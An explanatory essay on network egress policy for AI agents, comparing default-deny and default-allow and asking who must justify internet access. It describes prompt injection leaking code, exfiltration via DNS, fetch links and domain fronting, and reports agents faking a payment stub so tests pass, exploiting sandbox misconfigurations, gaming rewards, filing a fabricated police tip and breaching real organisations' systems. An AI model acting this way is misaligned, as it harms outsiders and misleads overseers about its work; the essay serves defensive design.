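# Burden-of-proof rules for AI agents' internet access, and how teams decide when to grant it

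## What outbound network access gives an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools that let it act on a computer, such as by reading a file, running a command or searching the web. Some of those tools send network traffic out of the agent's environment, which engineers call egress. Companies that write software with agents, and laboratories that train and test the models, now routinely decide whether to permit it. A common rule is to block egress until someone shows why a task needs it, which puts the burden of proof on the person asking. How sensible that rule is depends on how much a connection helps the agent and what can go wrong once the agent has one.

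In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settles on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. Anthropic describes the same loop to programmers who build on its Claude models. The model replies to a task with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Listing the files in a folder might take two or three turns, while reorganising a module and updating its tests can take dozens of calls. Because the model chooses each step after receiving the last result, nobody can list in advance exactly which connections an agent will try to open.

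### From tool call to outside server

Suppose an agent has to install a JavaScript project's dependencies. It calls its shell tool with the command `npm install`. The program that runs the agent's loop holds this request before anything reaches the network, and Anthropic lets developers add hooks there, which are pieces of code that can change or block a tool call. This is the earliest point at which a policy can block the request, but a check here can use only the text of the command. `npm install` doesn't specify a server, and a script that the agent wrote two turns earlier could contact any server.

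If the call goes ahead, the command can start inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's code can read, change or contact. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to switch the sandbox on. The operating system then enforces it around each shell command and every process it starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command on Linux runs in its own network space with no connection to the outside, while macOS by default blocks every connection from the command except one to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.

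npm sends the proxy the hostname registry.npmjs.org, which the proxy compares with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and in an ordinary interactive session the first request for a new domain waits for the user to allow or deny it. If the domain is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). It refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, including the one where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. Without this check, someone who controlled an allowed domain could point it at the user's own machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar check and also blocks names whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the check as best-effort, since a name's address can still change between the check and the connection.

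The proxy only then opens a connection to the registry, which may still reject the request, for example because a login is missing. If the registry accepts the request, it sends back the files, the model receives the command's output as text, and the loop repeats.

The DNS lookup is one of two weak points in this chain that matter for any policy. In Claude Code, the proxy looks up a name only after it has passed the list. A sandbox that lets its code look up names freely can leak data even if it blocks every other connection, because the query travels to whoever runs the name server for that domain. A program can put a stolen password in front of an attacker's domain name and look up the result. In *How to design networking for secure AI-agent sandboxes*, Daniel Adeboye (2026) counts neglect of DNS among the common mistakes. He writes for Northflank, which sells such sandboxes, but the explanation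 above does not rely on his account.

The other weak point is that Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the client supplies and, by default, does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this through domain fronting, in which it gives the proxy the name of an allowed site and then, inside the encrypted connection, asks the same hosting network for a different site. Teams that worry about this can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

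### Search, fetch and code

An agent installs packages through the shell, and it can also reach the web through a search or page-fetching tool. Closing one route does not close the others.

With provider-run search, the company that serves the model searches on its own computers and passes the results to the model, without involving the agent's sandbox. OpenAI's *Web search* gives an example in which an agent answers a question from NASA's website with its environment set to "none". The query still leaves, and its destination depends on the provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, by default answers searches on its Bedrock model service from its own index and cache, so no request data leaves its boundary for retrieval. Microsoft uses its Bing search service and warns customers that its Data Protection Addendum does not apply to data sent there. An agent that puts a customer's name or an unreleased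 product into a query discloses it to whoever handles the search, under terms that the team may not have read.

Search also comes in live and cached forms. In a live search, the agent contacts real sites and they respond, while in a cached search it reads stored copies without contacting the sites. OpenAI's search tool for developers offers both and defaults to live search, whereas Codex defaults to the cache. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* lists the cache's drawbacks: pages may be missing or stale, sites that block crawlers or require a login may not appear, and a result may not show when OpenAI made the copy. Cached search does prevent the agent from acting on a site, since the agent never contacts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that a cached page can still contain malicious instructions.

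A fetch tool retrieves the full text of a page at a given web address. In the version that Anthropic offers to developers, Anthropic's servers request the page or answer from a cache, and the model can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The restriction matters because an agent can leak data just by requesting a page. If it requests a page on an attacker's site and the address ends in a secret key, the attacker can read the key in the site's logs.

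Willison (2025) first thought that Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses supplied by the user, which would have been a strong defence. He then found that it also accepts addresses from earlier tool results, so a hostile page could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the order in which an agent opened them would spell out a secret. Anthropic says that some risk remains and advises developers to disable the tool if leaks are a concern.

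Network access from code is much broader than search or fetch. A program can contact any server over any protocol and send any amount of data, using any password or token it finds on the machine. A search discloses a query and a fetch discloses an address, but a script can upload a whole repository, place an order, or delete a record in somebody's database. Codex users allow this broader access if they turn on network access for commands and leave off the separate proxy feature that would restrict traffic to listed destinations.

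These routes are controlled separately. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains applies to sandboxed shell commands but not to the WebFetch tool, which has its own permission rules. The agent may therefore still have internet access even if `curl` fails inside the sandbox.

### What agents use the connection for

Installing packages is the most common need in software work, and the easiest to specify. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* contains a preset list of about 70 domains commonly needed to build software. The list includes package registries for most programming languages, download sites for Linux distributions, registries of ready-made container images, and the source-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Some entries, such as pkg.go.dev for Go, host documentation.

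Some of this traffic can happen before the agent starts. The cloud version of Codex runs a setup script with full internet access to install dependencies, removes any stored secrets, and then starts the agent, which works offline by default. This is enough if the project's dependencies are known in advance, but not if the agent discovers partway through a repair that it needs another library or its manual.

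Other uses are harder to list beforehand. An agent that builds a payment page may need to call the payment company's test service, and one that investigates a fault may need to query a database. Web research is the hardest to list, because nobody knows which pages will be useful until the agent finds them.

### Three kinds of harm

Most engineering teams worry first that an agent will leak data. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue whose description contains a command and a polite request to run it and report the output. The command sends the latest code change to an outside server. An agent that runs the command leaks the user's work while doing, as far as it can tell, what the task required. This is called prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives the user's request and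 the stranger's text in the same stream of words.

An agent with network access can leak code even without an attacker. GitHub put a firewall around its Copilot coding agent to guard against both malicious instructions and "surprising behavior from Copilot", either of which can send code to the wrong place. What a leak can contain depends on what the agent can read, so in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) Anthropic insists on isolating files and network together. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and without file isolation, it could alter the system around it to regain network access. For its cloud service, Anthropic also keeps sensitive credentials out of the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to each approved request to GitHub.

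Connections also bring material in. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists malicious payloads from unauthorised sources among the threats its agent firewall addresses, and OpenAI also lists code whose licence restricts its use. A poisoned package does damage on the user's own machine, but its author usually also needs an outgoing connection to collect the data it finds.

Harm to outside systems is a separate risk because the people affected never agreed to the experiment. An agent can overload a server, post something false or exploit a flaw without any stolen data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude wrongly submitted on real websites. In one run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude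 submitted a police tip with invented contents, which ended up as spam. The tip involved no secrets, so protecting the user's secrets would not have prevented it. Anthropic judges the real-world impact of these cases to have been minimal.

Network access can also invalidate a test, even when no data leaks and no one outside the laboratory is harmed. For example, a laboratory might test how well a model finds bugs by taking an old bug from an open-source project, restoring the code to its state before the fix, and setting the agent to work. The fix is still on the project's public page, so an agent with a connection can download it and pass. The score then measures the agent's ability to search, and the laboratory may believe the model has an ability it lacks. The harm is greater in training, where rewarding a model for copied answers teaches it to copy.

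The usual safeguards do little to stop an agent from looking up the answer. A cached copy of the web may contain it just as the live web does. OpenAI's preset list of allowed domains is reasonable for engineering, but it includes github.com, where the answer may also be posted.

### Engineering work and the laboratory

How much each harm matters depends on where the agent runs, and two settings need separate treatment. In one, a company or an individual uses a finished agent for engineering work. The agent has private code and working credentials within reach, and the people using it want a result by the end of the day. Leaks are the main danger, and a blocked package causes an immediate, visible problem. Looking up an answer is usually harmless, because a developer whose agent finds the published fix for a bug has what she wanted.

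In the other setting, a laboratory trains or evaluates a model, often before release and sometimes on tasks that would be crimes outside a test. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the laboratory may tell the model to break into a machine. The target is meant to be a mock-up inside the sandbox, but if a connection to the real internet is open, the model can follow the same instruction and break into a stranger's server. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

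Laboratories thus have to check whether the access they meant to block is really blocked, as well as decide whether to grant it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* separates sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to get out, from misconfigurations, in which somebody left a way out. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no escapes in the evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It has since deployed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to watch for models that probe a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

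An agent's setting depends on the work it does, not on the organization using it. Anthropic's own engineers use Claude to write software, which raises the same questions about packages and credentials as using a coding agent at a bank.

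## Default-deny and default-allow

The rules for an agent's internet connections will have gaps, because nobody can foresee every server it will try to reach. The default determines what happens to a request that no rule covers.

### A policy and its default

One can write a network policy as a function that takes a connection request and returns allow, deny or ask. The request consists of whatever facts the firewall or proxy can observe, usually a hostname and port and sometimes the program that is calling. Each rule covers some requests and assigns them a value. If d is the default, the policy P gives, for any request r:

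P(r) = the value from the first rule that matches r, or d if no rule matches.

The order of rules matters because they can overlap, as when one rule allows a whole domain and another forbids a single host inside it. Many firewalls check their rules in sequence and stop at the first match, while others check the deny rules before the allow rules, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*.

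Default-deny sets the default, d, to deny, and default-allow sets it to allow. Two policies with identical rules but opposite defaults differ only in how they treat unlisted destinations.

"Ask" postpones the decision until a person answers. OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip maker NVIDIA, blocks an unlisted connection and shows it to an operator. NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026) explains that the operator can approve the destination for the current session, but has to edit the policy file to add it permanently. If nobody is there to answer, the program needs another default, which will decide almost all of these requests when an agent works overnight.

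A default-deny policy can still permit some connections. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default* (2026), OpenShell's standard policy includes rules for package installs and for operations in git, the version-control program. Even the sealed sandbox that Anthropic asks outside testers to use for cybersecurity evaluations has one permitted destination, the interface their program uses to reach the model.

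A blocklist is a set of deny rules, usually paired with default-allow. It protects only against destinations that somebody has already identified. *Network egress control* (2026), by Stride, a consultancy that assesses agent environments, objects that nobody can list every destination an attacker might use. For example, an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on any blocklist yet.

Telling the model not to connect doesn't change what the firewall allows, so only the model's compliance prevents a connection that the firewall would permit. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, an early survey of how to control access to shared computers, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) took the view that a mechanism people can deliberately bypass helps against mistakes but has little value as protection.

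Anthropic now asks its testing partners to instruct the model not to access the internet and to enforce that instruction. It wants the instruction worded as an order ("You should not access the internet") rather than a statement of fact ("You do not have internet access"). In the July 2026 incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

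### Six requests

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's checkout code. The team has written two rules, one that allows the package registry and one that denies a site that distributes malware. The agent makes six requests while it works.

The agent downloads a library from the registry. It then tries to open the library's documentation and connect to the payment company's test service, which the test must reach to pass. The agent also follows hidden instructions in the library's readme file, trying to fetch a script from the malware site and send the project's configuration file to an upload site that nobody on the team has heard of. Finally, it finds the address of the company's customer database in a settings file and tries to connect, though the repair doesn't require it.

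| Request | Right answer | Default-deny | Default-ask | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry (allow rule) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Library documentation (no rule) | Allow | Deny: wrong refusal | Ask | Allow |
| Payment test service (no rule) | Allow | Deny: wrong refusal | Ask | Allow |
| Malware site (deny rule) | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Unknown upload site (no rule) | Deny | Deny | Ask | Allow: wrong permission |
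| Customer database (no rule) | Deny | Deny | Ask | Allow: wrong permission |
| Wrong refusals | | 2 | 0 if the person answers correctly | 0 |
| Wrong permissions | | 0 | 0 if the person answers correctly | 2 |

Default-ask looks best, but it interrupts someone four times and depends on four correct answers. The result is the same as default-allow if that person approves everything, and the same as default-deny if they are away and unanswered requests expire.

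Between the other two the count is a tie, which is an accident of the example. Half of the unlisted requests here are bad, and in ordinary work the share is surely far smaller. Let p be the share of unlisted requests that the policy ought to refuse, L the average loss from a wrong permission, and c the average cost of a wrong refusal. Default-deny is then the cheaper policy when

pL > (1 − p)c.

If one unlisted request in a hundred is bad, default-deny is the better rule only when L, the average damage from a wrong permission, is more than 99 times c, the damage from a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, L must be more than about sixteen and a half hours of work. A leaked copy of the customer database would do far more damage than that, but a leaked copy of code that is already public would do none.

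A team can also reduce the errors by writing better rules, but this is easier under default-deny. Once the developer has seen the payment test fail, she can add the payment company's test service to the allowlist. Under default-allow, she could block the customer database in advance if she thought of it, but not the upload site, because she had never heard of it.

### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder made this difference a design principle. They call it "fail-safe defaults", credit it to E. Glaser in 1965, and say that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that designers of a large system will overlook some things, so anything they overlook should be closed by default. They also argue that mistakes are easier to notice this way. If someone forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses a legitimate user, who notices quickly, whereas a forgotten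 prohibition lets the wrong person in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

In the checkout example, if a default-deny policy doesn't list the payment service as allowed, the agent gets a connection error and the test still fails. If a default-allow policy doesn't block the upload site, the agent sends the configuration file to a stranger's server and reports success, and the developer merges the repair without seeing any sign of the upload.

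The argument for default-deny assumes that refusing access is safe. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. Refusing the people inside would be unsafe, though, because a locked exit would trap them in a fire.

Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed the goal of a computer system is the use of information, so a user who is refused access keeps what she had before. But refusal can do harm when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack stopped building heaters from reaching their server, and the heaters rebooted repeatedly to restore the connection until the heating shut down.

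Most of an agent's work fits the older assumption. When a sandbox refuses a request for documentation, the code stays as it was. But an agent that has stopped a production server and needs one more connection to restart it is in the same position as the heaters. A refusal would leave the server down. A team that uses agents to operate live systems has to work out what state a refusal at each step would leave the system in.

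### What the firewall guidance requires

NIST applied the principle to network traffic in its firewall guidelines (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), which advise organisations to block all inbound and outbound traffic that their policy does not expressly permit. The guidelines call this "deny by default" and recommend it because hosts, protocols and applications come and go, so a list of traffic to block goes out of date. Scarfone and Hoffman are less strict in a later passage on TCP and UDP, the protocols that carry most internet traffic. They observe that organisations generally use looser rules for outgoing connections, because most let their users reach applications on millions of outside hosts.

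A firm that puts its agents under default-deny egress holds them to a stricter rule than firms have usually applied to their staff. The reason for the looser rule applies to an agent that does web research, but not to one that repairs tests and needs only a handful of hosts. NIST's document history shows no revision of the guidelines after 2009, so they predate agents of this kind.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more recent. Its control SC-7(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, requires organisations to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. The accompanying discussion applies this to outgoing as well as incoming traffic. The previous revision, reproduced in csf.tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, limited the rule to managed interfaces, the controlled points where one network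 meets another. The current revision also lets an organisation apply it to systems it names, which could include an agent's sandbox.

NIST (2025) issued the current edition, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025, mainly to deal with software updates and patches. *System and Communications Protection*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, uses the same release in a catalogue last modified in May 2026. DISA, the US defence department's information systems agency, has its own version of the rule in its *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which has assessors check that a firewall denies traffic between network zones by default.

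NIST assigns SC-7(5) to moderate- and high-impact systems, where a breach would do serious or severe damage, but not to low-impact systems. It has not yet applied these controls to agents specifically. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a NIST project to adapt the catalogue to AI, proposes one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but the only outline released so far covers predictive AI.

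Anthropic adopted default-deny for its own computing clusters, blocking all outbound traffic by default, as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. It does not describe the exceptions, though clusters that train and serve models presumably need some. The setting did not affect the July incidents, which happened in a testing partner's environment, because a default governs only the traffic that passes through the firewall or proxy enforcing it.

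### When nobody sees the refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrong refusals to be noticed because a person who can't open a file complains. An agent receives the refusal as a line of text and keeps working. In the checkout example, it might write a stand-in for the payment service that always reports a successful payment. The test then passes, and the developer has no reason to suspect a problem. If the sandbox blocks the documentation, the agent may write the code from memory of an older version of the library, and that code may work or may fail a month later.

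Anthropic warns its testing partners that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents will often try other ways to complete it, which makes actions outside the permitted scope more likely. It therefore asks partners to confirm before a run that the challenge can be solved. Anthropic bases the warning on experience and gives no rate. The experience comes from cybersecurity evaluations, which Anthropic says select for persistence, so an agent fixing a software test may give up sooner. Still, refusing an agent a connection can lead it to do something riskier than making that connection, and Saltzer and Schroeder's argument does not account for this.

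Persistence also makes an agent more likely to find a hole in the firewall. Saltzer and Schroeder thought such flaws stay hidden because ordinary users don't try improper routes. An agent looking for another way to finish its task does try them, as models did with the misconfigurations in Anthropic's internal evaluations. For this reason, Anthropic wants its partners to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access, before the evaluations start.

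A team can recover much of the original argument for default-deny by having the proxy, rather than the agent, report which connections were refused. If the developer gets that list with the finished repair, she can see that the agent never reached the payment service, even if its summary omits this, and ask how the test passed. Without the list, wrong refusals and wrong permissions are both hard to notice. The case for default-deny then has to rest on the difference in harm, since a team can usually redo a poor repair but cannot undo a database leak.

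### Allowlists that grow

An allowlist grows unless someone prunes it, because people request new entries when a block stops their work, while leaving an old entry in place stops nobody's work. NIST describes the same pattern in firewalls, where a new one may start with rules for outgoing user traffic and incoming email and will likely have far more by the end of its first year. The security research firm Securosis finds that many organisations have firewall rules that are out of control, and that a surprising number either have no default-deny policy or don't enforce it tightly.

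Every new allow rule leaves fewer requests for the default to decide. A single rule that allows every hostname leaves none, so the policy behaves like default-allow, though the team may still call it default-deny and trust it as such. Stride warns that simply ordering that network access be restricted tends to produce an agent that can't function or an allowlist so broad that it is "decorative".

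Sharing one list among many agents speeds this up. If twenty tasks each need five sites that no other task needs, a shared list has a hundred entries, and every agent can reach ninety-five sites it doesn't need. With a separate list for each task, every agent can reach only the five it needs, but someone has to maintain twenty lists. Stride recommends separate lists, so that an agent that builds software and one that reviews it don't work under the same broad rule.

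SP 800-53 limits the growth of exception lists by requiring regular review. In the text that Open Security Architecture reproduces, an organisation must record why each exception is needed and for how long, review exceptions at a set interval, and remove those that no longer have an explicit need. Session-only approval, as in OpenShell, has some of the same effect without a review, because forgotten entries disappear when the session ends. But somebody then has to approve the same documentation site again in the next session. Repeated approvals can become tiresome, and NIST cautions in SP 800-53 that users may disable or avoid security mechanisms they find frustrating.

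### Logging instead of blocking

Default-allow is easiest to justify when a wrong permission would do very little harm. For example, a student might ask an agent to tidy up a public code repository on a rented machine that holds no passwords, has no route to a private network, and will be deleted in an hour. If the agent sends the code to an unknown upload site, the site receives something that anyone could already download. In the inequality above, L is close to zero, so even a few refused documentation pages would do her more harm than default-deny could prevent. SP 800-53 gives some support for matching controls to the risk. It leaves SC-7(5) out of its low-impact baseline, and it says that highly rigorous development procedures may add unnecessary cost where a system needs little trustworthiness.

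She can still log every connection. Saltzer and Schroeder call this approach "compromise recording" and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily but will damage the cabinet, so the owner will know. Knowing is enough if the owner can make the stolen thing worthless, as an army can by changing a battle plan or a developer can by cancelling a leaked password.

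They also explain why computer systems rarely relied on it. A computer break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever intruder can erase the record. Keeping the log on a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach it, largely solves the erasure problem. But someone still has to read the log soon enough to act on it. A log also doesn't help with irreversible losses, such as the publication of medical records.

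Even if the student's machine holds nothing of value, an agent running on it can still harm outside systems. Low stakes for the user therefore justify default-allow only if the agent is also unlikely to harm anyone else. That is much easier to believe of an agent that tidies code than of one instructed to attack a mock server.

A period of logging can also supply the allowlist for a stricter policy. Stride advises teams to first record what each agent contacts today, then permit the destinations its task needs and deny the rest. The logs have to come from ordinary, uncompromised runs, and someone has to review them before they become rules, or the upload site ends up on the allowlist.

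## Who must justify access

A default determines how the firewall handles an unlisted connection, but not who must make the case when the developer asks for an exception. Either she has to show why the agent should reach the payment company's test service, or the security team has to show why it shouldn't. The same question arises in every trial, where lawyers call it the burden of proof.

### Burden and standard of proof

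In law, the burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed claim, and the party that bears it loses if nobody proves anything. Suppose a customer sues a builder for leaving her roof unfinished. If neither side brings evidence, the builder wins, because the customer made the claim. In everyday argument, people similarly expect whoever challenges an accepted view to give reasons.

The standard of proof is how strong the proof has to be. The customer only has to show that her account is more likely true than not. A prosecutor also bears the burden of proof, but has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

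The burden of proof for an agent's network access is the duty to justify changing what the agent can reach. It falls on the developer when a connection is off by default and on the security team when it is on by default. The standard of proof can vary with the request. A one-line explanation might be enough for a documentation site, while a connection to a live payment system might require test results and someone watching the run. "Burden of proof" describes how such policies work and isn't the name of an established security model.

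Lawyers also separate the duty to produce evidence, which can pass back and forth during a trial, from the duty to persuade, which stays with one party. The same split is useful for access requests. Suppose the developer shows the approver a failing test and the blocked connection that caused it. If the approver thinks a mock payment server would be enough, he now has to produce evidence, such as a mock that passes the test. If neither convinces the other, the connection stays off, because the developer still has the duty to persuade.

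Computer security has had a version of this for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access. This discourages abuse by giving a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. They also say a conservative design should rest on "arguments why objects should be accessible, rather than why they should not". Levchenko (2017) reproduces that passage for computer security students in *CSE 127*.

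### Need, harm and detection

A requester may have to support three separate claims: that the task needs the connection, that the connection could do only limited harm, and that someone would detect and stop misuse.

The need for access is usually the easiest thing to show, because the developer can run the task offline and see what fails. She may also have to explain why a simpler substitute, such as a stored copy of the documentation, wouldn't be enough.

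How much harm an agent can do depends less on its task than on what it can read and change. A test service that accepts only fake card numbers can't charge anyone, and a sandbox without customer data can't leak it. If the developer ran the same repair on a laptop that held the company's live payment keys, the agent would have the same need for access but could do much more damage.

To show that misuse would be stopped, the requester needs a monitor, meaning a person or program that inspects the agent's activity and can raise an alert or end the run. The monitor also has to act in time, because a review months later can establish what happened but can't stop it. For example, Claude submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026. According to the police department's account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic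 discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days later.

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A good reason to give a model internet access, for example, doesn't show that the model will stay within its task. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 on a cybersecurity test in which the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic says the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

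The claims can partly make up for one another, though. Let V be the value of the connection to the task, q the chance that the agent misuses it, s the chance that a monitor stops the misuse before it does damage, and H the damage if nothing stops it. An approver who simply weighs costs and benefits should grant access when

V > q(1 − s)H.

Suppose internet access would save ten hours of work, the agent has a one-in-fifty chance of misusing it, and the damage would take a thousand hours to repair. With no monitor, the expected harm is twenty hours, so the approver should refuse. A monitor that stops three-quarters of misuse reduces the expected harm to five hours, which justifies granting access. Removing enough credentials from the sandbox to limit the damage to 250 hours of repairs has the same effect.

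Real values of q and s are much harder to get than these, and using H means treating a stranger's loss as interchangeable with the developer's time. Anthropic's rule for outside cybersecurity testers depends mostly on s. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope, so the burden of proof doesn't fall entirely on the party that wants access.

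### A studio, a university lab and a bank

Default-deny and the burden of proof often go together, but a team can have either without the other.

A games studio might block every unlisted connection from its agents but let anyone request a destination through a form, which a manager approves without reading. The studio has default-deny, but nobody has to justify access, because the manager would approve even an empty form. The block would still stop an agent that follows hidden instructions to upload a file to an unknown site, because nobody has requested that site. If agents can submit the form themselves, even this protection disappears, because the hidden instructions can tell the agent to request access.

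One university lab lets its agents connect to anything that isn't on a blocklist. Every Friday, the researchers go through the week's connections with a reviewer and add any destination they can't justify to the blocklist. The researchers bear the burden of proof even though access is allowed by default. Because the review happens after the connections, it can't prevent a password from leaking. It suits problems that a team can fix afterwards, such as an unnecessary paid service.

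If a bank blocks all connections from its agents and has no procedure for exceptions, its rule doesn't set a burden of proof, because no evidence could change the answer. Lawyers call this a conclusive presumption. Such a rule may be sensible for an agent that practises attacks on mock servers, because one mistake could hit a real company. But the bank has to get the rule right from the start, because it will never receive the requests that might show where the rule is wrong.

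### Least privilege, precaution and safety cases

The principle of least privilege, also in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. It limits how much access is granted, while the burden of proof determines who has to argue for access. A team could insist on a detailed justification and then open the whole internet, which would satisfy the burden of proof but violate least privilege. Or an administrator could use logs to limit each agent to the sites it uses, without anyone having to make a case. Least privilege also considers only need, so a program that needs a dangerous privilege may have it even if no one could detect misuse.

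The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Its milder form allows a government to act against a serious threat before the science is settled. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a risky activity to meet a high standard of proof that it is safe. Access rules also cover ordinary, well-understood risks, such as a leaked password, and their standard of proof can be low. Precaution can also be a reason both to grant access and to refuse it, as when an agent needs a connection to restart a production server and either decision could cause serious harm.

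A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one is one way to meet a burden of proof, but it takes a lot of work. A laboratory that wants to test a model's hacking skills on the live internet might reasonably have to write one, but a developer who wants to read a software library's manual shouldn't have to. A safety case also focuses on harm and how to control it, and may not address whether the task needs internet access.

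### The case for putting the burden on the requester

The argument has four premises:

1. A connection can harm outsiders who never consented to the agent's work.
2. Some of that harm cannot be undone.
3. The requester knows best why the task needs the connection.
4. A refusal is usually reversible.

Therefore, the requester should have to justify access.

The premises about outsiders, lasting harm and reversible refusals support keeping a connection off until someone decides whether to allow it. They don't show who should investigate the request, since a security team could keep everything off and do that itself. The only reason to give the requester this work is that she knows the task, so the argument for doing so is weaker when she can't say what the task needs.

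### Outsiders and the people who act for them

The organisations affected by the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had not agreed to take part in any test. Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27. People in that position can't object to a connection beforehand, so only the approver can consider their interests.

The team that wants the access may also see the harm differently from the people who suffer it. In its October 2026 report, Anthropic counted the false tip among cases with minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police agreed that their safeguards had limited the effect, but they objected to "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information" and called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Someone other than the requester should therefore help judge the harm, even if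 the requester may know best why the access is needed.

An approver has a reason to refuse even requests that pose no threat to outsiders. His name is on the approval if the agent leaks a database, but nobody is likely to trace the loss to him if he refuses and the developer loses two days. Putting the burden of proof on the requester makes refusing easy, because he can always say that she hasn't shown enough.

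Approvers can also be too lenient. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and people review the flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't explain why, but it says problems were arriving faster than it could filter or fix them. Reviewers with a backlog may prefer whichever answer lets the work continue. The comparison is loose because these reviewers were judging training tasks rather than network access, but it counts against the idea that fear of blame always makes people too strict.

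Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A team whose approvers refuse too often could likewise tighten its criteria for refusing access. Once a requester has shown evidence that the task needs the connection and that the possible harm is limited, an approver who refuses would have to name a specific danger the requester hasn't dealt with, rather than just say there isn't enough evidence. The approver would still make the decision, and would put their name on refusals as well as approvals.

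### Irreversible harm and impossible proof

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy, which it could do because it owned the model and had kept the copy. In a later evaluation, the same model exploited a flaw in a university's public analysis tool to run commands on the university's server. Anthropic has no earlier copy of that server to restore. The university could perhaps repair any damage, but nobody could undo a leak of secret information.

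Nobody can prove that harm won't happen, even when the harm could be permanent. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised actions a negative requirement, because it is met only if every possible route to a violation fails. In the pages that Levchenko reproduces, they report that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all found ways to get at information without authorisation. They knew of no complete method for building a large system without such flaws. Proof is even harder for an agent, because it chooses its own next step. If a requester must prove that her agent will never misuse a connection, her request will always fail, and the policy will have the same effect as the bank's ban but require more paperwork.

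Lawyers call an impossible demand for proof like this one a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. The usual remedies are to move the burden to the other side or to give the party that has it additional rights. Moving the burden would be risky here, since an approver can't prove that an agent will misuse a connection any more than the developer can prove that it won't.

A requester can't show that an agent will behave, so it is better to ask them to prove facts that together would limit the damage if it misbehaves. For example, they can show that the sandbox holds no customer data, that its only password works on a test account, and that the proxy permits only two named hosts. An approver can check each of these in a few minutes.

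Claims about monitoring are harder to check, because a test can include only the misuse that somebody thought of. Anthropic ran its new safeguards against the cases in its October report, and according to Search Engine Journal, they blocked every one. That is a reasonable minimum, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is much weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A requester who relies on a monitor therefore needs a stronger case than one who has removed the thing worth stealing.

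### Research without a list of destinations

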